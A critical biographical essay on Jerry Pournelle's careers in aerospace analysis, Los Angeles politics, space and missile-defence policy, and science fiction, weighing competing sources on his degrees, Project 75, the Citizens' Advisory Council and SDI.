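# The professional life of Jerry Pournelle, 1933–2017

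## Degrees, aerospace work and Los Angeles politics, 1933–1970

Jerry Eugene Pournelle (August 7, 1933 – September 8, 2017) was an American aerospace analyst who became a science-fiction novelist, an adviser on space and defence policy, and a computer columnist. He came from Shreveport, Louisiana, grew up near Memphis, Tennessee, and served in the US Army during the Korean War. After a year at the University of Iowa, he moved to the University of Washington in Seattle, where he earned his degrees. Most readers know him for the novels he wrote with Larry Niven or for "Computing at Chaos Manor", his column in the magazine *Byte*, but he did not make his living by writing until his late thirties.

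| Years | Work |
|---|---|
| 1950–52 | US Army |
| 1957–64 | Boeing, Seattle: human factors tests, later weapons analysis |
| 1964–65 | Aerospace Corporation, San Bernardino: editor of Project 75 |
| Mid-1960s | North American Aviation, later North American Rockwell |
| 1966–69 | Pepperdine, Los Angeles: teaches history and political science |
| 1969 | Mayor Sam Yorty's re-election campaign, then the mayor's office |
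| 1970 | *The Strategy of Technology*, with the strategist Stefan Possony; starts freelance writing |
| 1971 | First published science-fiction story |
| 1973 | President of the Science Fiction Writers of America |
| 1974 | *The Mote in God's Eye*, with Niven |
| 1980 | Starts the *Byte* column; begins chairing a private council on space policy |
| 1998–2017 | Chaos Manor website |

The early job dates come mostly from the Encyclopedia.com entry *Pournelle, Jerry (Eugene)* and may be unreliable. The entry lists him on a Republican board in San Bernardino County, California, from 1960 to 1964, but its job list has him working in Seattle at that time. The dates for his time as chair of the space council, 1980 to 1994, come from *Jerry Pournelle Remembered*, a colleague's tribute (Smith, 2017).

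### Which degrees he held

University of Washington records show three degrees for Pournelle: a BS in psychology in June 1955, an MS in psychology with a speciality in experimental statistics in March 1958, and a PhD in political science in March 1964. Later biographies list more degrees. Locus' obituary, *Jerry Pournelle (1933-2017)*, adds a psychology PhD in 1960 and describes the master's as one in statistics and systems engineering. InformationWeek's short biography, *Jerry Pournelle*, credits him with two master's degrees and two doctorates, as does John F. Carr, his assistant for some twenty years, in *What was Jerry Pournelle really like?*

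The university's count is better supported. The university awarded the degrees, and its count fits the library catalogue, which lists the political science dissertation and a 1957 master's thesis on personality needs and leadership in small discussion groups. A psychology doctorate would also have required a dissertation, but none of these biographies gives a title for one.

The number of biographies doesn't count for much either, because they probably draw on one another or on Pournelle. In *Podcast Part 1*, a convention interview, Dern quotes the note that once accompanied the *Byte* column. The only doctorate the note mentions is the one in psychology. The New York Times obituary, *Jerry Pournelle, Science Fiction Novelist and Computer Guide, Dies at 84* (Genzlinger, 2017), mentions "several degrees" but names only the PhD in political science. The confusion may come from his Boeing job,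 which the Encyclopedia.com entry describes as "aviation psychologist and systems engineer", since the two unsupported degrees are in those fields, but this is a guess. A registrar's database can also be incomplete, so the psychology PhD isn't impossible, but nobody should repeat it as fact without a document.

### The dissertation and the two-axis chart

In his 1964 dissertation, *The American Political Continuum*, Pournelle examined whether the left–right line is useful for studying American political movements and concluded that it is not. He later restated the argument for general readers in a column for the science-fiction editor Jim Baen.

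Pournelle traces the political terms "left" and "right" to the seating of the French National Assembly during the Revolution. Aristocrats and clergy sat on the Speaker's right, and since the richer delegates generally wanted less change, a delegate's seat was briefly a fair guide to his politics. By his account, new alliances broke the pattern within a year. The terms survived, but no single variable underlies them. If the line from left to right measures satisfaction with existing affairs, reactionaries do not belong on the right, because they want to overturn a great deal. The line also puts communism and fascism at opposite ends, although both reject personal freedom.

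Pournelle replaced the line with two axes at right angles. The horizontal axis is attitude to the state, running from a view of government as unmitigated evil on the left to worship of it on the right. The vertical axis is attitude to planned social progress. He also called this rationalism, the belief that society has problems that reason can solve. Pournelle thought that complete confidence in planning was itself an act of faith, so he did not mean a high position as praise, and he had little patience with either extreme. His test case for the vertical axis was a custom whose purpose nobody understands, which is why the radical wants to dismantle it and the conservative leaves it alone.

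Communism belongs at the top far right of this chart, since communists want an all-powerful state and expect planning to work. Nazism belongs at the bottom far right, because its theorists appealed to the *Volk* and the leader in place of reason. This is more informative than calling the two movements opposites, because it shows that they agree about the state. The anarchism of Mikhail Bakunin, the nineteenth-century Russian revolutionary, belongs at the bottom far left, because it was hostile to the state and had no rational plan for what should follow. In a note to the column, Baen used coordinates that seem to run from 1 to 5, with the state first. On that scale communism would be near 5/5, Nazism near 5/1 and Bakunin near 1/1. Baen put himself at 2/4 and Ronald Reagan at 4/2.

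The second axis also explains a quarrel that puzzled Pournelle's readers, between two kinds of self-described liberals. Both believe in reason, but the nineteenth-century liberal distrusted the state, while the modern American liberal wants to use it. They therefore appear at the same height on the chart and far apart horizontally.

In *The Pournelle vs. Nolan Chart*, William M. Briggs prefers Pournelle's axes to those of David Nolan, a libertarian politician who used personal and economic freedom, but he objects to one placement and would put fascists and socialists in the same quadrant. Briggs calls this a minor criticism, but it looks more serious because fascist governments did plan. Germany, for example, adopted a Four Year Plan in 1936. Nazism belongs at the bottom of the chart if judged by its doctrine, but somewhat higher if judged by what its ministries did. Pournelle read political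 philosophies to find what divided them, and his column gives no rule for placing movements whose theory and practice differ. Two careful people could therefore put the same movement in different places, which is a problem for Pournelle's main claim that the scheme gives every major movement a place of its own. The case against the single line still holds, because it depends only on the examples that the line sorts badly.

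### Boeing and Project Thor

Pournelle joined Boeing in 1957, years before he finished his doctorate. He began in human factors research, which studies how people perform physically and mentally in machines and harsh surroundings so that engineers can design equipment people can operate safely. He spent two years there as chief of an experimental stress programme. Part of the work concerned how much heat an astronaut could stand, and his publications include a 1959 study, *Human Temperature Tolerance in Astronautic Environments*.

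Pournelle best described the job in his account of the Boeing 707's oxygen masks, which Isegoria's *Hey Pilot, open the doggone window!* (2012) reposted. As he told it, an airliner lost cabin pressure above 40,000 feet within a month of the first commercial flight. The masks dropped, but the passengers didn't know how to use them. The aviation regulator told Boeing it would ground the fleet unless the company showed within thirty days that the system was safe.

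Pournelle and a Boeing flight surgeon, Don Stuhring, spent three weeks at the University of Washington's altitude chamber. Boeing had a better chamber, but they wanted outsiders to help collect the data so that nobody could question it. Their subjects were paid volunteers from the university, young and old, sick and healthy. The chamber simulated an emergency in which the plane lost pressure, descended rapidly to 10,000 feet, and then descended gradually to 5,000. The subjects used the masks while the team monitored their heart rate and blood oxygen. Because the subjects could move freely, the signals contained a lot of electrical noise, which Pournelle filtered out with a bank of analogue computers. The reviewing boards accepted the results, and the 707 kept flying.

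He and Stuhring also took part in discussions of whether the aircraft should have windows that the cabin crew could open to clear smoke. Pournelle leaned towards the windows because a fault that filled the cabin with smoke might well disable a ventilation system run from the cockpit. He thought a stewardess using a handle would be more reliable than damaged hydraulics.

Pournelle was writing more than fifty years later and got some details wrong. He called the 707 prototype the "Dash 90" instead of the Dash 80, and he called the 707 itself the Stratocruiser, which was an earlier propeller airliner. These errors are small, and the design of the tests makes sense, but he is the only source for the claim that he and Stuhring saved the fleet from grounding.

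Boeing later moved him to strategic analysis of proposed weapons. This was operations research, which began in military planning and uses mathematics and statistics to compare ways of running an organisation or designing a system. The analyst works out what a weapon would do, what it would cost and what else the money could buy, often before the weapon exists. Pournelle liked to say that he had written more science fiction in this job than the novelist Robert Heinlein. "I didn't have to put characters in mine", he said, according to the New York Times obituary reposted by Isegoria.

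Project Thor, the best-remembered idea from these years, was a plan to drop tungsten rods from orbit. The rods would carry no explosive and would do damage through their speed, without radioactive fallout. Tungsten is very dense, so a slender rod loses less speed to the air, and its very high melting point lets it survive the heating.

Each kilogram of a moving object carries v²/2 joules of kinetic energy, with v in metres per second. At 3 kilometres per second, that is 4.5 million joules, slightly more than a kilogram of TNT releases. At nearly 8 kilometres per second, the speed of a low orbit, it is about seven times as much as TNT, though the rod would lose some of that energy in the atmosphere. A ten-tonne rod would strike with the energy of somewhere between ten and seventy tonnes of TNT. That is a lot of energy to deliver to one buried bunker, but a tiny fraction of the roughly 15,000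 tonnes at Hiroshima.

InformationWeek's note lists Project Thor among Pournelle's work at Boeing but cites no Boeing document. Accounts that give a date put the idea in the late 1950s, though there is better evidence that his job then involved testing masks and heat tolerance. He may well have had the idea at that time, but it is much less clear how far Boeing took it.

According to Carr, Pournelle left because the stress tests ended and the company promoted him to management. "I'm the worst damn people manager you can find," Pournelle told him.

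### Project 75 and the integrated circuit

In 1964 Pournelle moved to the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advised the US Air Force on missiles and space. He edited Project 75 there, a study of the ballistic missile technology the Air Force would need for its 1975 force. InformationWeek places the study at Boeing, but the Aerospace Corporation is more likely, because the study surveyed the whole field and the Air Force would hardly have wanted one contractor to judge the others. Pournelle later managed several studies of advanced concepts.

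In the interview with Dern, Pournelle said the study had found that missiles needed on-board guidance and had therefore recommended that the Air Force encourage heavy investment in "large-scale integrated circuits", chips that carry many electronic components made together. He said this "pretty well produced the computer revolution", his largest claim about the period, and added that he'd had no notion of it at the time.

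The engineering link between missile guidance and integrated circuits is sound. *Inside the guidance system and computer of the Minuteman III nuclear missile* (2024), an account of a later missile, explains the principle. Instruments on a stabilised platform measure acceleration, which is integrated over time to give velocity and again to give position. The missile needs no outside signal, so an enemy has nothing to jam. But small errors grow. If an accelerometer is off by one ten-thousandth of the force of gravity, the missile's velocity will be off by about 18 centimetres per second after three minutes of powered flight. Over a further half-hour of coasting, that error alone causes a miss of some 300 metres. The computer must be fast enough to do these calculations in flight, and small, light and tough enough for a rocket. Integrated circuits helped with all of these requirements.

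The two most important early customers for integrated circuits, the Apollo and Minuteman II programmes, had committed to the technology before Project 75 could have recommended anything. NASA and its designers at MIT chose integrated circuits for the Apollo guidance computer in 1962. In the same year, Texas Instruments began designing custom chips for the guidance system of Minuteman II, the Air Force's next missile, which made its first test flight in September 1964. Makers of related parts were also seeking Air Force business by 1963. An advertisement that year in Air Force and Space Digest (1963) offered "integrated thin film microcircuitry", a different technology from the single-chip circuit, and described equipment for mass-producing it. On-board guidance wasn't new either, since the first Minuteman had gone on alert in 1962 with an inertial system.

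By March 1967 the chip industry was also influencing missile design, as designers chose among the chips that an established industry could supply. In *The airborne 4 Pi computer*, Carroll and Jenny (1967), two IBM engineers describing their company's new machine, wrote that general-purpose computers had until then been too big and expensive for anything as expendable as a missile. They credited the change to widely available integrated circuits, along with better packaging and faster memories.

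A weaker version of the claim could be true. "Large-scale" integration usually means chips with hundreds or thousands of components, which manufacturers were only beginning to attempt in the later 1960s, and Project 75 may have helped steer Air Force research money towards them. Showing that would require connecting the study's recommendation to a later budget or contract, which Pournelle didn't do in the interview. The general connection between the two industries is not in dispute, and BBVA OpenMind's *Computers and Space Exploration* traces it to the origins of the electronic computer in the 1940s. It seems fair to believe that Project 75 recommended integrated circuits and that this was good advice, but the government's decisive early purchases were already under way.

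He next worked for North American Aviation, the prime contractor for the Apollo command module. Biographical accounts describe him as associate director of operations research in the Space Division of North American Rockwell and credit him with a part in the Apollo programme. The Encyclopedia.com entry lists lower-ranking titles, "systems scientist" and then "research specialist and proposal manager", and indicates that he had left by 1966. North American took the Rockwell name only after a merger in 1967, so that name, at least, is an anachronism for the period. The two sets of titles could describe successive jobs, but nothing in the entry supports the directorship.

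### Pepperdine and Mayor Yorty

From 1966 Pournelle taught history and political science at Pepperdine, then a small college in Los Angeles. He continued to do defence work, including a 1968 paper for the Air Force called *Stability and National Security*, and also worked for private clients. According to Carr, one of these clients, James Vaughn, represented a group of Texas millionaires alarmed by the upheavals of the late 1960s. They paid Pournelle for what he called "The Revolution Study". He concluded that the republic would survive and a successful left-wing revolution was unlikely.

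Carr adds that Pournelle soon decided academic life didn't suit him, and in 1969 he went to work for the re-election of Sam Yorty, the mayor of Los Angeles. Pournelle was a Republican and Yorty a Democrat, but Yorty had backed Richard Nixon for president in 1960 and 1968. LA Weekly's *Sam Yorty, 1909-1998* reports that Yorty won 26 per cent of the vote in the April primary, against 42 per cent for Tom Bradley, a Black city councilman and former police officer, and then turned to racial and anti-communist attacks. Yorty won the run-off on May 27. According to Mitchell, in *Round 1*, a history of the contest, race had become a major element of Yorty's campaign, and Bradley said afterwards that the polls had given no indication of the result.

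Pournelle was the campaign's research director, under campaign director Henry Salvatori, though Carr remembers the job as speech-writing. Either role would have put him close to the campaign's message, but Carr describes no particular speech, and without one it would be unfair to blame Pournelle for the worst of the material.

In September 1969 Yorty named him executive assistant to the mayor, in charge of research. He reportedly resigned after two weeks. This is consistent with Carr's account, in which they promoted him to a desk job after the campaign and he quit. The Encyclopedia.com entry lists him as "executive assistant to mayor of Los Angeles and director of research, 1969–70". The title is accurate, but the dates suggest that he served for about a year, and a reader would naturally assume that he helped run the city. Even a long-serving aide would have found that hard, because the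 mayor's office was weak. Mitchell explains that elected boards ran the schools, the county ran welfare and public health, and the police were semi-autonomous.

In 1970 Pournelle was a consultant to the Professional Educators of Los Angeles, a group that opposed unionising the city's teachers. He had already published a thriller, *Red Heroin*, under the name Wade Curtis, and Locus dates his career as a freelance writer from 1970.

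## The Strategy of Technology and the space policy council

In 1970, the year he turned freelance, Pournelle published *The Strategy of Technology*, a book on how to win the Cold War without fighting. His co-author Stefan Possony was a Viennese political scientist who had fled the Nazis, worked with US military intelligence, and become a specialist in communism at the Hoover Institution in California. A third author, Francis X. Kane, was an Air Force colonel who headed space and missile planning at Air Force Systems Command. The first edition left out Kane's name, and Pournelle and Possony added it after he retired.

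### Technological war

Possony and Pournelle define technological war as the deliberate use of a country's technological base, and of particular advances it produces, for strategic ends. It goes on in peacetime. When one side fields a weapon that makes the other's weapons obsolete, the other must either accept a weaker position or spend heavily to regain its former one. Repeated often enough, this can badly strain an economy. Possony and Pournelle thought the United States was already in such a war with the Soviet Union and could lose it without noticing.

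Possony and Pournelle wanted strategists to direct technology because research produces more possibilities than any country can afford to develop. If nobody sets a goal, engineers and budget officers choose projects piecemeal, and the country ends up with good machines that serve no common plan. Dimmitt (2020), in a dissertation on Air Force officers' writing during the Vietnam War, identifies a school of "technologists" who put technology ahead of strategy. Possony and Pournelle were natural allies of this school and shared its enthusiasm for technology, but they put strategy first.

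*The Strategy of Technology* borrowed initiative, surprise and pursuit from ordinary warfare. Missile defence, which the book recommended in a chapter called "Assured Survival", shows how the three fit together. A state that starts building a defence takes the initiative, because its opponent's missiles lose some of their value and the opponent has to compete in an area it did not choose. Surprise comes from a defence that works in a way the opponent hasn't prepared for, such as a laser in orbit instead of a rocket on the ground, so that countermeasures start years late. Pursuit means improving the defence while the opponent is still catching up, instead of treating the lead as safe and moving the money elsewhere. Michaud's history of the American space movement, *Reaching for the High Frontier* (1986), points out that the orbiting laser was one of the book's own suggestions. The physicist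 Arthur Kantrowitz had proposed something similar in 1965.

The obvious objection is that technological leads rarely last. FPRI's *War and Technology* (2007), an essay on the history of weapons, doesn't mention *The Strategy of Technology*, but it supports this objection by noting that armies learn from their enemies and copy captured weapons. *The Strategy of Technology* answers with pursuit, in which a country that expects to lose its lead keeps renewing it. But this only works if renewing the lead costs less than copying or defeating it, and often it doesn't. In missile defence, for example, a decoy can be much cheaper than an interceptor. In 1985 Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms-control adviser, turned this concern into a formal test, which required a defence to be cheaper to expand than the missiles needed to overwhelm it.

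*The Strategy of Technology* uses its best-known example, a comparison of the Apollo programme with military aircraft of the same era, to make a point about management. The passage comes from a later edition and is reprinted in Isegoria's *The Strategy of Technology and Project Management* (2007). Apollo's managers had one goal. They divided the work into narrow tasks, delegated authority, and paid for parallel approaches to the critical problems in case one failed. The landing came a little over eight years after President Kennedy set the goal. The B-1 bomber and the new fighters went through repeated reviews, which didn't save money, and by the book's count took sixteen years or more to get from design to service. The book's model of speed is the P-51 fighter of the Second World War, which it says went from drawing board to combat in under a year.

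Some of this history is wrong. The P-51 prototype flew in October 1940, but the aircraft did not see combat until May 1942, about two years after design work began. *The Strategy of Technology* dates the first of the new fighters to the mid-1970s, although the F-14 flew in 1970. Apollo had a great deal of money as well as good managers, and NASA took more than 4 per cent of federal spending at its peak. A fixed goal and delegated authority probably helped, but the comparison can't show how much.

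The American Political Science Review carried a review of the book, *The Strategy of Technology* (1974), four years after publication. The claim that the service academies and war colleges used the book as a textbook is better known. In *The Strategy of Technology*, the introduction to a re-set online edition, casey-martin repeats this claim, but casey-martin liked the book enough to typeset it. The usual citation is a 1999 article by an Air Force major, written nearly thirty years after the book was published. The claim is plausible, since Possony had taught serving officers and Kane knew the Air Force from inside. A syllabus or reading list would be much better evidence, and without one "required reading" is too strong.

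### The meeting in Tarzana

Pournelle's second attempt to shape policy began with Ronald Reagan's election in November 1980. The L-5 Society, which campaigned for human settlements in space, and the American Astronautical Society wanted to present a space policy to the new administration, and Pournelle organised a meeting for this purpose. According to Michaud's *Organizing for Politics* (1986), a chapter of the same history, neither of the expected chairmen could come, so Pournelle chaired the meeting and remained chairman afterwards. The meeting took place on 30 January 1981, so Smith's starting date of 1980 is slightly too early.

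The group met for three days at the house of Larry Niven, Pournelle's regular co-author, in the Los Angeles suburb of Tarzana. It called itself the Citizens' Advisory Council on National Space Policy. It was a private group, despite the official-sounding name. Pournelle invited the members, and the L-5 Society, a foundation and the members themselves funded it.

Michaud's list of guests includes the former NASA administrator Thomas Paine, the astronauts Wally Schirra and Gordon Cooper, the physicist Freeman Dyson, and the novelists Robert Heinlein and Poul Anderson. He also names John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of artificial intelligence research, and adds that many members were not conservatives. A shorter list in Gluckman's *Space, The Crucial Frontier* (1981), published in the L-5 Society's newsletter, includes McCarthy, Possony, and managers from the aerospace industry.

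They had to find a plan for the next budget year that Reagan might accept and set a course for the following twenty years. For the first task, they produced what they called an insurance plan, which Gluckman's article reproduces.

| Project | Cost in fiscal 1982 | Total cost | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base in low Earth orbit | $5 million | $4 billion | 1988 |
| Halley's Comet flyby | $20 million | $600 million | 1986–87 |
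| Space solar power | $30 million | $200 billion | 1990–2000 |
| Asteroid or lunar polar mission | $50 million | $300 million | 1984 |

The first-year cost comes to $105 million, while Reagan was cutting about $600 million from NASA's budget. The Council was trying to keep options open cheaply. Nearly all of the eventual $205 billion was for solar power satellites, which would collect sunlight in orbit and beam the energy to Earth. The members wanted $30 million a year for research and a decision on whether to build the satellites only after some design had proved economic.

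For the longer term, the council wanted a permanent human presence in orbit by 1990, a base on the Moon by 2000, and a larger role for private firms. It gave missions that added to what the country could do in space priority over scientific missions that only added knowledge. One committee called its report "How to Save Civilization and Make a Little Money".

The dates were far too hopeful. NASA sent no probe to Halley's Comet, and the first piece of the International Space Station went up in 1998. Clementine, an American spacecraft funded by the missile-defence programme, mapped the Moon from polar orbit in 1994, ten years late.

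Missile defence took up only a small part of the first report, in which the Council wrote that beam weapons in space "may develop into reliable missile defenses". It became the main subject after Reagan's speech of March 1983. The Council met again that August and called for immediate deployment, a position that Pournelle described to Michaud as a compromise between technical factions. He and the novelist Dean Ing turned much of this second report into a book, *Mutual Assured Survival* (1984). Reagan praised its "verve and vision", according to Broad (1985) in the New York Times. In an essay reposted in Marxist Update's *Thomas M. Disch on Newt Gingrich's sci fi* (2012), the critic Thomas Disch acknowledged the president's blurb but did not accept that Pournelle was an official policy guru.

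Pournelle also had a friend in Congress, Newt Gingrich, a Georgia Republican first elected in 1978. Gingrich had become interested in space independently of Pournelle, and in December 1980 he was already urging a campaign worker to start a political action committee for it. Pournelle wrote the preface to Gingrich's 1984 book *Window of Opportunity*, which backed missile defence from orbit. Gingrich was then a junior member of the House minority, so he could publicise these ideas much more easily than enact them.

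### Who was behind the 1983 speech?

On 23 March 1983 Reagan ended a routine television address on defence by asking scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), and several members of the Council came to believe that they had started it.

Niven made the boldest claim. Deadline Pundit (2007) quotes him as saying that the scheme "was first-drafted at my house in Tarzana" by about fifty people under Pournelle, and that it bankrupted the Soviet Union. Heinlein similarly attributed the speech to "endless effort by a mere handful of us" in a 1985 letter, which the historian Patrick McCray quotes in *The Right(wing) Stuff*.

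In 1999 Norman Spinrad, another science-fiction writer, used the boast to accuse Pournelle's group of backing SDI to get the military to pay for a "chimerical" programme that would eventually help people settle space. The Space Review's *Forces of darkness and light*, which reports research by the historian Peter Westwick, summarises the accusation in these terms. Pournelle replied that the Council had written parts of the 1983 speech, but not all of it, and had supplied much of the background. He added that the Council's aim was to win the Cold War, not to promote space travel.

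Evidence from the 1980s is a better guide to motive than either man's memory. The charge was already going around in 1985, when the novelist Frederik Pohl told Broad that most of the authors supporting SDI wanted "to trick the military into spending money on space". In the same article, Pournelle called the military "the deepest pocket" and one of the best ways to get into space, but said he had lots of other reasons for supporting SDI. He said this openly to the New York Times, so he wasn't tricking anyone. But his 1999 reply was too simple, because promoting space travel clearly was one of his aims. He even wanted crews of five or six on each of a hundred battle stations, which would have put at least 500 Americans in orbit. Still, he had argued for missile defence in 1970, long before there was a Council or a budget to divert, and I see no good reason to doubt that he meant it.

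The claim to have written parts of the speech is harder to support. The best evidence for it is a set of letters that Pournelle showed or described to Michaud. In them, Robert McFarlane, the deputy national security adviser, acknowledged receiving a report, and Reagan and his science adviser, George Keyworth, complimented the Council on its work. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *They Called It Star Wars* (2012), the same three men worked on the missile-defence passage: McFarlane drafted it with Keyworth looking over his shoulder, and Reagan then reworked it by hand.

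But a polite letter doesn't show that anyone used the report. Victor Reis, who handled space issues for Keyworth, told Michaud that the Council's reports never reached the president and had little effect on policy. Accounts of how the first report was delivered also differ. Pournelle said that a courier took it to the Reagan adviser William Clark within hours, while the L-5 Society said that Richard Allen, the national security adviser, had read it and that a copy had gone to Reagan's desk. Both could be true of different copies. It is more telling that, in Michaud's 1986 account, Pournelle claimed Reagan had borrowed from the Council in a different speech, the State of the Union address of January 1984. Michaud compared the texts and found some similarities. If the Council had also written part of the much more famous 1983 speech, Pournelle would probably have mentioned it, although he may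 have been discreet while Reagan was still in office.

McCray calls the evidence circumstantial. He grants that White House officials would not have wanted to admit taking advice from science-fiction writers, but he knows of no document that links Heinlein's advocacy to the speech. Westwick likewise found no contemporary evidence that the Council played a direct part. J. Peter Vajk, who attended the first meeting, had written in 1978 that lasers in space would make long-range missiles "totally obsolete", but "obsolete" is too common a word for its use in the speech to show a connection.

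Reagan's interest in missile defence was also older than the Council. His Secretary of State, George Shultz, traces it in memoirs reproduced by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation. The physicist Edward Teller briefed Reagan on it in 1967. In July 1979 Reagan toured the air-defence headquarters in Colorado and learned that the country could track an incoming missile but not stop it. The Republican platform of 1980, published six months before the Council first met in Tarzana, promised research on missile defence. A small White House group was discussing a move into space by September 1981, and in February 1983 the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave Reagan an encouraging report. Shultz was not present for most of this and relied on what others told him later, but the platform is a public document.

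Space-based defence had other advocates. Max Hunter, an engineer at Lockheed, began working on it seriously in 1970 and circulated a paper on orbiting lasers in 1978. By the end of 1979 he and three colleagues were briefing senators. In 1981 Daniel Graham, a retired general, founded a lobbying group called High Frontier, which proposed 432 satellites carrying fifty small interceptors each, or 21,600 in all. The group briefed Reagan in person twice. Such access was rare, and even Teller was frustrated by his lack of it until September 1982, according to *Remembering Reagan and SDI* (Westwick, 2008).

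Any influence the Council had most likely came through Graham, who took part in its work, hired staff from the L-5 Society, and at some point belonged to the secret White House group. Westwick thinks space enthusiasts helped build support for SDI by arguing for it in public, a much smaller and more believable claim than Niven's. *The Wrath of Khong* (Slaughter 2024), a study of earlier science fiction and military space policy, suggests how this sort of influence works. Stories helped policymakers picture a situation and judge what was right, but not estimate whether a policy would succeed. Pournelle's remark to Broad that armies have always built roads to new frontiers is similarly good at helping people picture and judge a policy, but it doesn't help them estimate whether the policy would work.

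SDI came closest to testing whether the doctrine in *The Strategy of Technology* could bankrupt the Soviet Union. The United States spent about $30 billion on the programme and never deployed the space-based defence. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Politburo minutes show that Mikhail Gorbachev was obsessed with SDI. But the doctrine requires the opponent to spend more than it can afford, and Gorbachev's worry is not evidence of Soviet spending.

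### The Quayle briefing and the DC-X

In 1989 Pournelle, Hunter and Graham briefed Vice President Dan Quayle, who chaired the new National Space Council at the White House. They wanted a reusable rocket that could reach orbit without dropping any stages. Ordinary rockets drop empty stages on the way up, which saves weight but throws away expensive hardware.

The difficulty comes from the rocket equation, Δv = vₑ ln(m₀/m₁), where Δv is the change in speed the rocket needs, vₑ is the speed of its exhaust, and m₀ and m₁ are its masses with full and empty tanks. Reaching orbit takes about 9.3 kilometres per second, including losses to drag and gravity, and burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second. The full rocket must therefore weigh about 8.3 times as much as the empty one. Propellant makes up about 88 per cent of the lift-off weight, which leaves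 12 per cent for the tanks, engines, heat shield, landing gear and cargo. If the structure is even slightly overweight, the rocket can carry no cargo.

McDonnell Douglas built the DC-X for the SDI programme under a 1991 contract worth about $60 million. It was a small-scale vehicle that could not reach space, meant to show that a rocket could take off, land upright on its engines, and fly again soon afterwards with a small ground crew. It first flew in August 1993. NASA later took it over and in June 1996 flew it twice in 26 hours. The next month a landing leg failed to extend, and the rocket fell over and burned.

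The main account of how the briefing led to the DC-X is a tribute posted by Smith and signed by Gary Hudson, a rocket designer and Council member. Hudson writes that Pournelle spent years talking a quarrelsome Council into supporting the idea before taking it to Quayle, and that the meeting "opened the door on a new space age". Hudson was a friend of Pournelle's and had argued for reusable rockets himself, and he doesn't say what Quayle did next. The SDI programme also had its own reason to want cheap launches, because by then it planned to put several thousand small interceptors in orbit. Even so, the Council has a better claim to the DC-X than to Reagan's speech. A photograph shows the three men with Quayle, they asked for a particular kind of rocket, and the government paid for a test of it two years later.

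## Science fiction, Larry Niven and the writers' association

Pournelle spent years trying to sell science fiction before anyone bought it. While still at Boeing, he began sending stories to John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding* (later *Analog*), who had made Heinlein and Isaac Asimov famous. Campbell turned them all down. Pournelle's first two novels, *Red Heroin* (1969) and *Red Dragon* (1971), were thrillers published under the name Wade Curtis. Campbell finally bought "Peace with Honor", which ran in *Analog* in May 1971, two months before Campbell died.

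Two years later Pournelle won the first John W. Campbell Award for new writers, named after the editor who had kept rejecting him. George R. R. Martin, later the author of *A Game of Thrones*, was one of the five other finalists and describes the ceremony in Toronto in *A Sadness* (2017). He couldn't afford a ticket to the banquet, so he came in after the meal. The Hugo trophies had not arrived, and the winners got empty bases. The toastmaster presented the biggest prize first, and people left as he worked down the list, so hardly anyone but the finalists and their friends saw Pournelle get his plaque. Martin says nobody was surprised that Pournelle won, though George Alec Effinger came close enough for the organisers to give him a plaque for second place. Afterwards Martin bought Pournelle a drink and asked him for a story for an anthology of the finalists' work. Pournelle agreed, provided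 that Martin could pay competitive rates.

### The CoDominium and its mercenaries

"Peace with Honor" was the first CoDominium story. In the series, the United States and the Soviet Union rule the Earth together and keep the peace for about a century by stopping scientific research and political change. This amounts to a truce in what Pournelle and Possony called the technological war. In America, "Taxpayers" work, while "Citizens" live on welfare in walled districts where the government supplies food and drugs. The CoDominium also ships people, some of them by force, to colony planets. After it collapses, a First Empire rises and falls. A Second Empire then tries to end war by putting all human worlds under one government, whether or not they agree.

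Many of the stories follow John Christian Falkenberg, an officer in the CoDominium's marines who becomes a mercenary commander. In "The Mercenary" (1972), the CoDominium is abandoning the colony of Hadley, whose economy can't support its population, and a party with a large urban following is about to take over. Falkenberg's soldiers trap the party's supporters in a stadium and kill many of them. Pournelle based the episode on the events of 532, when the emperor Justinian's generals massacred rioters in the Hippodrome at Constantinople. He wanted readers to ask whether a massacre could be right if the alternative was ruin for everyone.

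In *Science Fiction*, a column on Niven and Pournelle in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, John Pierce wrote that Pournelle had revived the galactic empire and believed in it. According to Pierce, Pournelle took "the virtues of militarism and imperialism" seriously as humanity's only hope, at least in some conditions. Pierce also found the setting lazy. He argued that authoritarian government may well return, but without dukes and court ceremony, because old customs don't recur.

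Pournelle's admirers can reasonably reply that he could forecast an empire without wanting one. Brown (2019), in *First Contact Goes Awry*, traces the Empire to Pournelle's belief that history is cyclical and that empires are among the forms of government that recur. *A Spaceship for the King* (1973) also shows the Empire from the viewpoint of a weaker society. Its heroes live on a backward planet that will become a colony unless they can show that they have spaceflight, so they try to build a ship before imperial officials notice. Espen, in *A Spaceship for the King*, praises the novel's "depth of historical and psychological subtlety", though he also quotes a Kirkus review that called the expanded version superficial.

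I think Pierce was unfair about the Empire and closer to the truth about the mercenaries. The CoDominium is corrupt and clearly no ideal. But Pournelle sets up each crisis himself. Obsidian Rook's *Pournelle* (2019), a former fan's account written partly from memory, describes Pournelle's habit of taking something unthinkable and trying to "contrive circumstances where you would have to think it". In the Hadley story, he decides that the crowd's party would wreck the colony and that no milder remedy will work. A reader can follow the logic and still doubt that real crises are so clear-cut.

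### Writing *The Mote in God's Eye*

Larry Niven was the better-known writer when the two began working together. His novel *Ringworld* (1970) had won both the Hugo and the Nebula, the field's main awards, and readers admired his aliens. Obsidian Rook believes that Pournelle deliberately sought a more popular partner. This fits Pournelle's methodical efforts to make a name for himself, but he remembered the partnership's beginning more warmly. In *Survival with Style*, in a passage reprinted with one of his columns, he said the two had known from their first story conference that they ought to work together.

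For *The Mote in God's Eye* (1974), Pournelle supplied the human history and Niven most of the aliens. Pournelle reportedly insisted on his own setting because he couldn't believe in Niven's, where the United Nations governs the Earth. In their 1976 essay "Building *The Mote in God's Eye*", they wrote that each was strong where the other was weak, and that at first they had been too polite to criticise each other's pages, which left faults they had to cut later. In Middletown Public Library's *Interview with Larry Niven* (2018), Niven said that his own work starts with an idea, usually from research he has been reading for fun.

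Pierce guessed from the style that Niven had drafted the two middle parts, and Pournelle most of the first and at least half of the last, but he acknowledged that they had rewritten heavily to hide the joins. According to Brown, who draws on Niven's recollections, the book took years, and Heinlein recommended changes and copy-edited the final draft. Heinlein had therefore helped to improve the book when he made his much-quoted remark that it was possibly the finest science-fiction novel he had ever read.

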